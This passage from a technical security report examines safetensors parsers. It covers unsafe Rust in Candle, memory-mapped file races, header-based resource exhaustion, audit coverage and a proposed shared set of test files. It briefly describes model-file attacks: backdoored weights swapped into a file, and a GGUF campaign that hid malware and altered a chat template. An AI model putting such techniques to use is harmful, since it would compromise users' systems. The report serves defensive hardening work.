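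Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes that don't involve memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55832* (2026) describes another flaw in tract, published in June. An ONNX model can keep its tensors in a second file and give that file's location. Tract didn't restrict the location, so a malicious model could make it read any file the program could access, and the contents could appear in the model's output. A safetensors header has no field for a file location, so it can't direct a loader to another file.

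### Unsafe code that measures the buffer

Hugging Face's Candle library also uses `from_raw_parts` when it reads a tensor's bytes as numbers in place. The function is safe to use only under certain conditions. In *candle_core/safetensors.rs*, Candle deals with them as follows:

| Condition | What Candle does |
|---|---|
| The buffer holds as many numbers as the slice's length | Divides the buffer's real length by the size of one number and rounds down |
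| The address suits the number type | Checks that the address is a multiple of the number's size, and copies the data if it isn't |
| The bytes are valid values of that type | Accepts only integer and floating-point types, for which any bytes are valid |
| Nothing changes the bytes while the slice is in use | Relies on whoever supplied the buffer |

Tract didn't meet the first condition. Candle ignores the shape when it calculates the slice's length, so a false shape can't make the slice longer than the buffer. Candle would create a slice of seven numbers from tract's 56 bytes, whatever shape the header declared.

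The code that copies unaligned data has fewer checks and is safe only for a tensor that has passed `validate`. But Candle's public `Tensor::from_raw_buffer` function runs the same code on any bytes a program gives it. If the bytes are unaligned and don't make up a whole number of entries, Candle could write past the end of its buffer, even if the program itself has no unsafe code. As with `TensorView::new`, a safetensors file can't trigger this through the normal loader. One extra length check would prevent it.

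### When a mapped file changes

Candle can't guarantee the last condition when the buffer is a memory-mapped file, because other programs can still write to the file. Candle maps files with the memmap2 library. According to Servo's copy of the library's source code (*memmap2/lib.rs*), changing a mapped file can cause undefined behaviour, which means Rust no longer guarantees anything about what the program does.

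If another program shortens the file, Rust's bounds check doesn't help, because the slice keeps the file's original length. Linux then normally ends the reading program with a signal called SIGBUS. In a Rust forum thread, *How unsafe is mmap?*, a developer of the search tool ripgrep calls this a good outcome, because the program stops before a memory error can occur.

Overwriting the file without changing its length can be worse. The compiler assumes that the bytes in an ordinary slice stay the same, so the compiled program may read a number from the file twice. Suppose a program checks that a number is below 100 and then uses it as a position in a table of 100 entries. The compiler can remove the table's bounds check and have the program read the number again for the lookup. If another program has changed the number to 1,000,000 in the meantime, the lookup goes far outside the table. Another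 participant in *How unsafe is mmap?* warns that the worst case is a flaw an attacker can exploit.

Most weights are only multiplied and added, so a changed weight would usually just make the model's output wrong. Changing the header is riskier because the safetensors library treats it as a Rust string, which has to remain valid UTF-8. If a program gives the library a memory-mapped file, the library checks that the header is valid UTF-8 and then passes the same bytes to the JSON parser as a string. Another program could change those bytes between the two steps. Ripgrep also maps files, but its developer notes that it never treats the mapped bytes as a Rust string.

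An attacker would need permission to write to the file and would have to change it during the short time that parsing takes. Somebody with that permission could more easily replace the weights with backdoored ones. The risk is greatest on shared storage, where one user may be able to change a file that another user's program is reading.

Rust marks the mapping call `unsafe` because another program could change the file while it is mapped, and the compiler can't check for that. The caller has to ensure that the file doesn't change, but the mark doesn't enforce this. According to a comment on the file-mapping function in the Rust compiler's source code, "in practice most callers do not ensure this".

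The compiler's developers use a private mapping, which keeps a program's own changes out of the file. If another program later changes the file, those changes may still appear in the mapping. The Linux manual, in a copy hosted by Harvard's CS50 course, leaves this unspecified.

Rust programmers expect a library to pass this warning on to its users. GitLab's security advisory *maxminddb's `Reader::open_mmap` unsoundly marks unsafe memmap operation as safe* describes a library that didn't pass it on. Python has no equivalent of `unsafe`, so someone who loads a mapped safetensors file from Python relies on the same condition without any warning in the code.

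A program can avoid the problem by reading the file into its own memory first. Candle's `load` function does this, so its callers need no `unsafe` block. But the program then has to read the whole file before it can use any tensor, and it needs enough memory to hold the file. The `memmap2` library has a stricter function, `map_if_safe`, but it would reject an ordinary model download because it couldn't confirm that nobody can change the file.

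### When a crash matters

By default, a panic ends only the thread (one of the tasks a program runs at the same time) where it occurs, and a programmer can catch it with `catch_unwind`. The whole program ends if the panic is in the main thread and isn't caught, or if the developer has chosen to stop the program on every panic. `catch_unwind` can't catch a SIGBUS, which normally ends the whole program.

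As with the Python exceptions in oLLM and fastsafetensors, a crash does little harm on a laptop unless the program has hours of unsaved work, but it can interrupt every customer of a shared server. If the server reloads the same file each time it restarts, it will keep crashing until someone removes the file. Running each customer's model in a separate process limits the damage to one customer.

A file can also slow a server down without crashing it. PhonkAlphabet, in *Vulnerability Report*, describes a safetensors file whose header lists 100,000 dummy tensors. The library limits the header's size but not the number of entries, and it has to parse every entry before it returns any tensor. PhonkAlphabet says this could use up all of a server's processing power or memory, but gives no measurements.

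That seems very unlikely with 100,000 entries. An entry for an empty tensor can be as short as 57 bytes:

`"t00001":{"dtype":"U8","shape":[0],"data_offsets":[0,0]},`

At that length, the header would be about 5.7 million bytes, less than 6% of the cap. A modern JSON parser should parse it in well under a second. Processing time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries, so an attacker can't cause a sudden slowdown by adding more.

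A header at the cap could list about 1.75 million such tensors. Empty tensors need no data, so the file would be almost all header, and it would pass every check in `validate`. The library builds several structures in memory for each entry, which together probably take up a few hundred bytes per entry, so the whole header might need around a gigabyte of memory, several times the size of the file. Hugging Face writes in the README that loading should never take more memory than the size of the file, but that reasoning covers only the tensors' data, not the parsed header.

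A gigabyte is little for a server that runs large models, and an attacker who can upload models could send an enormous valid one instead. The header matters more to a service that expects to do little work per file, such as a scanner or a website that only displays tensor names and shapes. Such a service could run out of memory if it processed many of these files at once.

PhonkAlphabet recommends that the library limit the number of tensors and suggests parsing headers with restricted resources. Restricting resources is more useful for a public service, because a limit on time and memory also covers oversized models and undiscovered flaws.

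## Does the 2023 review still describe the code in use?

Trail of Bits reviewed one snapshot from March 2023, and the code has changed a good deal since. After version 0.3.1, which fixed the main findings, Patry and colleagues published 17 more releases, ending with 0.8.0 in June 2026. Two test versions of 0.9.0 followed in September. The file layout is still the same, but the size calculation the reviewers criticized has changed twice, first to stop the overflow and then to allow numbers smaller than a byte.

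### Sizes in bits

In March 2023 the library calculated a tensor's size by multiplying its number of entries by the number of bytes per entry. That no longer works for every type, because three of the twenty types in version 0.7.0 are smaller than a byte (one has 4 bits and two have 6). According to a note in *safetensors/tensor.rs*, the library switched from bytes to bits in version 0.6.0, more than two years after the review.

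Because a tensor has to fill whole bytes, a 6-bit one needs a multiple of four entries, since four 6-bit numbers fill exactly three bytes. The rule applies to the tensor as a whole and not to each row. A 2 by 3 table of 4-bit numbers takes up

2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bits,

or three bytes, so the library accepts it. But the second row starts after 12 bits, in the middle of the second byte, and a program can't read that row alone. According to Hugging Face's README, the library returns an error for any such read. Lazy loading is thus less flexible for these types.

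Counting in bits also makes the numbers eight times as large, so they overflow sooner. This hardly matters on a 64-bit computer, but on a 32-bit one the size in bits has to stay below 2³², which limits a tensor to about 537 million bytes. A word table with 100,000 rows of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 819,200,000 bytes. The old calculation could handle this, but the new one returns `ValidationOverflow`. Five of the 16 prebuilt Python packages for version 0.8.0 are for 32-bit systems, although few people are likely to run large models on them.

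`TensorView::new` still does not check the multiplication for overflow, so the switch from bytes to bits makes wrapping slightly easier to trigger there. A list of 2⁶¹ single-byte numbers now wraps to a size of 0, but did not before.

The library still includes `size`, the old function for sizes in bytes, but marks it as deprecated. It divides the number of bits by 8 and rounds down, so it returns 0 for all three small types. Sample code in the library's comments still uses it to calculate a tensor's length. A programmer who copied that sample and tried to save a 4-bit tensor would declare a length of 0 bytes. The library would catch the mistake because saving runs `validate`, but that check would not protect a program that used `size` to reserve memory.

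The tests only partly cover the new types. The randomly generated tests include 4-bit and 6-bit tensors but skip any that don't fill whole bytes. Separate tests try a 4-bit tensor with three entries, but only through `TensorView::new`, which has its own copy of the calculation.

### Version 0.8.0 and unsafe code

Most of the changes in version 0.8.0 concern how tensors get into and out of memory. They include copying tensors directly into Apple GPU memory and writing files without holding Python's global lock, which normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time.

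| Change since the review | Does it touch size calculations? | Does it touch unsafe code? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked multiplication and the file length comparison (0.3.1) | Yes | No |
| Types smaller than a byte (0.6) | Yes | No |
| Two more 8-bit types (0.8.0) | Only by adding their widths | No |
| Reading with ordinary file operations (0.8.0) | No | It avoids memory mapping |
| Saving through a temporary file (0.8.0) | No | It removes one way to damage a mapped file |
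| Copying straight into Apple GPU buffers (0.8.0) | It depends on them | Almost certainly |
| Writing without Python's global lock (0.8.0) | No | Probably |

The GPU copy deserves the closest look because PyTorch reserves the buffer and the Rust compiler can't verify its length. If the code takes the buffer's size from the shape and the number of bytes to copy from the offsets, the copy is safe only because `validate` has already checked that they match. Candle's copying code depends on the same check.

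Saving a large model can take minutes, and if the library doesn't hold the global lock during that time, another thread can continue training the model. The file could then contain a mixture of old and new weights and still pass every check. The library would also be reading memory that the Rust compiler may assume is constant, which is also a problem with mapped files.

The review's "strong" rating for memory safety was based partly on how little unsafe code there was, so it can't be assumed to apply to bindings that also write into GPU memory.

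### Later audits and advisories

Andrew Brown's favourable one-line review for Wasmtime covered version 0.3.3, from August 2023, which is newer than the audit but older than the small number types and everything in 0.8.0. In April 2026, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation both published announcements about the project's future. Neither mentions a second audit, though it would have been natural to include one there.

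As of early December 2026, the reference library doesn't appear to have a CVE of its own, and in the autumn of 2026 the security company Snyk listed no direct vulnerabilities in the Hugging Face package. This is limited evidence of safety, because the lack of entries mostly means that nobody has filed any. Although Snyk's statement covers the package as a whole, its database has no entry for the overflow or the missing length check that Trail of Bits found in 2023, which early releases presumably contained. The two memory flaws in safetensors-cpp have no CVE numbers either. Snyk's count also leaves out dependencies such as `serde_json`.

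The bugs researchers have reported since the review are the unchecked multiplication in `TensorView::new`, the empty tensors that share an offset, and the header with 100,000 entries. None of these reports shows a safetensors file corrupting memory through the reference library. This is the best evidence that the loader has remained memory-safe, because the format is now an attractive target.

Flaws do turn up in code around the library. Large models are often split across several safetensors files, with a separate JSON index that matches each tensor name to a file. OSV's *Diffusers Path Traversal via weight_map Arbitrary File Read* describes a 2026 flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. Versions up to 0.39.0 didn't restrict the file names in the index, so an attacker could use `../` to make the program read safetensors files outside the model's folder. The index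 isn't part of the format, and neither `validate` nor the 2023 review covered it.

### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, repository and governance. Hugging Face's two core maintainers, Luc Georges and Daniël De Kok, sit on the technical steering committee and still lead the project from day to day. The repository now has written rules for how an outsider can become a maintainer.

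The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) claims that the project's move to the foundation improves security by minimizing risks "associated with model architectures and execution". It is unclear how, since a safetensors file contains no architecture and a change of owner doesn't change the parser's code. The practical benefit is continuity, because the format no longer depends on one company's interest in it.

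Hugging Face's plans matter more for security, because most of them touch the code that the reviewers worried about:

- Loading tensors straight onto NVIDIA, AMD and other accelerators, without first placing them in ordinary memory.
- Functions that let each GPU load only its share of a model.
- Formal support for more compact number types, including integers smaller than a byte and formats that compress numbers in blocks.
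- Use inside PyTorch itself as a way to save models.

Block formats could complicate the size rule. Suppose a future type stored 32 numbers of 4 bits each, plus one 8-bit scaling factor for the block. The block would take up

32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits,

or 17 bytes, while multiplying entries by width gives only 16. Hugging Face might avoid this by storing the scaling factors as a separate tensor. If it doesn't, every parser will need a new formula, and each formula is another chance to leave out a check.

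*Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) still lists safetensors among the foundation's six projects in December. The changes it describes to PyTorch itself, up to version 2.15, don't include a switch to safetensors.

### How many people use it

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) looked at how established projects responded to the format. In August 2024 the researchers started from 996,939 model repositories on the Hub and kept the 1,032 that were older than safetensors, had changed in 2024 and contained a saved model. They then went through each repository's history and identified the format of every model file from its contents.

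Only 418 of the 4,889 commits that involved model files, or about 9%, added a safetensors file. This understates adoption, because the commits go back to 2019 and nobody could have used safetensors before September 2022. A better measure is the share of repositories that had accepted a file from Hugging Face's conversion tool, which was about 39% of the sample. That is roughly 399 repositories, a number calculated from the 394 that also kept their old PyTorch files, which made up 98.7% of the group.

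Few of these projects switched on their own. The conversion tool's pull requests account for 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors. The tool accounted for 131 of them on 27 March 2024 alone. Casey and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face had just released a repaired version of the tool after HiddenLayer's report, but one organization accepting many requests at once would produce the same spike.

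They also collected 43,596 of the tool's pull requests from across the Hub. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open, though the share accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93%. The study treats the open requests as a possible sign of distrust, but neglect seems at least as likely an explanation, since many owners never asked for a conversion.

To learn what developers thought, the study analysed 418 discussions on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face (the same number as the commits, by coincidence). Many people were trying to find out how to load the files. Others had trouble installing the library, or saving or converting models. One developer wrote that speed mattered more than precaution, because safetensors files loaded much faster into an image-generation tool.

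The most serious complaint was that some models gave worse results after conversion. Casey and colleagues conclude that safetensors may affect the integrity of the weights. The format itself is probably not the cause, because the library writes each tensor's bytes unchanged and its tests compare tensors before and after saving. The converter must also handle tensors shared by two names, and developers in one of the discussions pointed out that safetensors treats these differently from PyTorch. A program that failed to reconnect the two names would produce bad output even if the stored weights were correct. Whatever the cause, owners have reason to test a converted file before merging it.

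Newer figures are less precise. Hugging Face said in April 2026 that "tens of thousands of models" use safetensors. That would be less than 4% of the 2.7 million models then on the Hub, which is implausibly low for the default format, so the company was probably speaking loosely or counting something narrower. The Hub has kept growing, and Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories in November (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Far more people certainly depend on a safetensors parser now than in 2023, when two consultants spent a week reviewing one.

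### Extending the assurance to other parsers

The 2023 review does not cover parsers written in C++, Go or OCaml. Four remedies could give those parsers some of its benefit, and they differ mainly in who has to do the work.

The reviewers themselves asked for a shared set of test files. The closest thing seems to be the 12 bad files in the Rust library's tests, but they are strings inside Rust source code, so the author of another parser would have to copy them out by hand. As the 85-byte file showed, the overflow tests among them would also miss some parsers that need them most. A more useful set might include these:

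| Test file | Correct result | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers, shape 2³² by 2³², no data | Reject | An unchecked multiplication, or one that returns 0 on overflow |
| Single bytes, shape 2³² by 2³¹, no data | Reject | The same mistake in a language with 63-bit integers |
| One million 32-bit numbers, four bytes of data | Reject | No comparison between the shape and the offsets |
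| Three 4-bit numbers in two bytes | Reject | Rounding a size up to whole bytes |
| A valid file with extra bytes at the end | Reject | No comparison with the file's length |
| An empty tensor and a real one, both starting at 0 | Accept | A table of tensors that uses the start offset as its key |
| Two names repeated with their offsets swapped | Reject, by the README | A parser that silently picks one entry |
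| A space before the opening brace | Disputed | Disagreement between the README and version 0.8.0 |

The second row matters because integers differ between languages. OCaml's ordinary integers have 63 bits on a 64-bit computer, so 2³² × 2³¹ wraps to 0, while the same product fits in an unsigned 64-bit variable. *Module Safetensors* documents an OCaml port of the format whose error names closely follow those in the Rust library. A port can reuse the list of errors, but the arithmetic behind them has to suit the new language.

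Extra bytes at the end of a file are also a practical concern. In the main campaign Düzgün found, attackers hid a Windows remote-control program after the last tensor in GGUF files and changed the chat template so that the model would print a command to unpack it. The scan found five malicious models in all, with 2,428 downloads. A safetensors parser that enforces the length rule would reject a file with undeclared bytes at the end, but an attacker could still declare those bytes as a tensor.

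Such files would be small and easy to make. Agreeing on the last two rows would be harder, because the README and the library seem to differ there. Publishing the set would force the maintainers to change one of them.

Validating files on every load takes even less work. The Rust library's tests include a model with the same 160 tensors as GPT-2, which have 246 dimensions in total. Checking every tensor's size in this file of about 548 million bytes takes 406 multiplications, 246 for the dimensions and 160 for the number widths. The delay would be negligible. safetensors-cpp would only need to call its existing validation function from its loading functions and make the multiplication in that function safe. The only real drawback is that some carelessly written files that used to load would be rejected.

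Fuzzing takes more effort. Each entry point needs a fuzzer that loads the file and reads its tensors. The fuzzer has to build plausible headers, since random bytes rarely form valid JSON with the right length in front. Besides looking for crashes, a developer could give every generated file to the Rust library too and look for files that only one of the two parsers accepts. Somebody also has to keep the fuzzer up to date, which didn't happen when safetensors-cpp gained its C interface.

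The fourth remedy is to wrap the Rust reference library instead of writing another parser. Candle, the Python bindings and tch, a Rust interface to PyTorch's C++ code, all do this. The tch source file on docs.rs, *tch/tensor/safetensors.rs*, imports the reference library's types for reading and writing. A wrapper gets every check and every later fix, and it always interprets headers the same way as the reference library.

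Wrapping the Rust library makes the build more complicated. A C++ developer can add safetensors-cpp by copying one file, while a Rust library needs a second compiler or a ready-made build for each system. The 16 builds of the Python package are small, at roughly 330 to 770 kilobytes each, but somebody has to produce them. Wrapping also leaves a boundary where Rust passes an address to C++ code, which handles the data from then on. The wrapper has to pass the buffer's real length along with the shape, or the C++ code will again depend on the file being correct.

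This choice will matter most inside PyTorch. Hugging Face's announcement doesn't specify whether PyTorch would call the Rust library or read safetensors files with new C++ code. If PyTorch's developers write their own parser, it could become the most widely used safetensors loader, and the 2023 review wouldn't have covered it.
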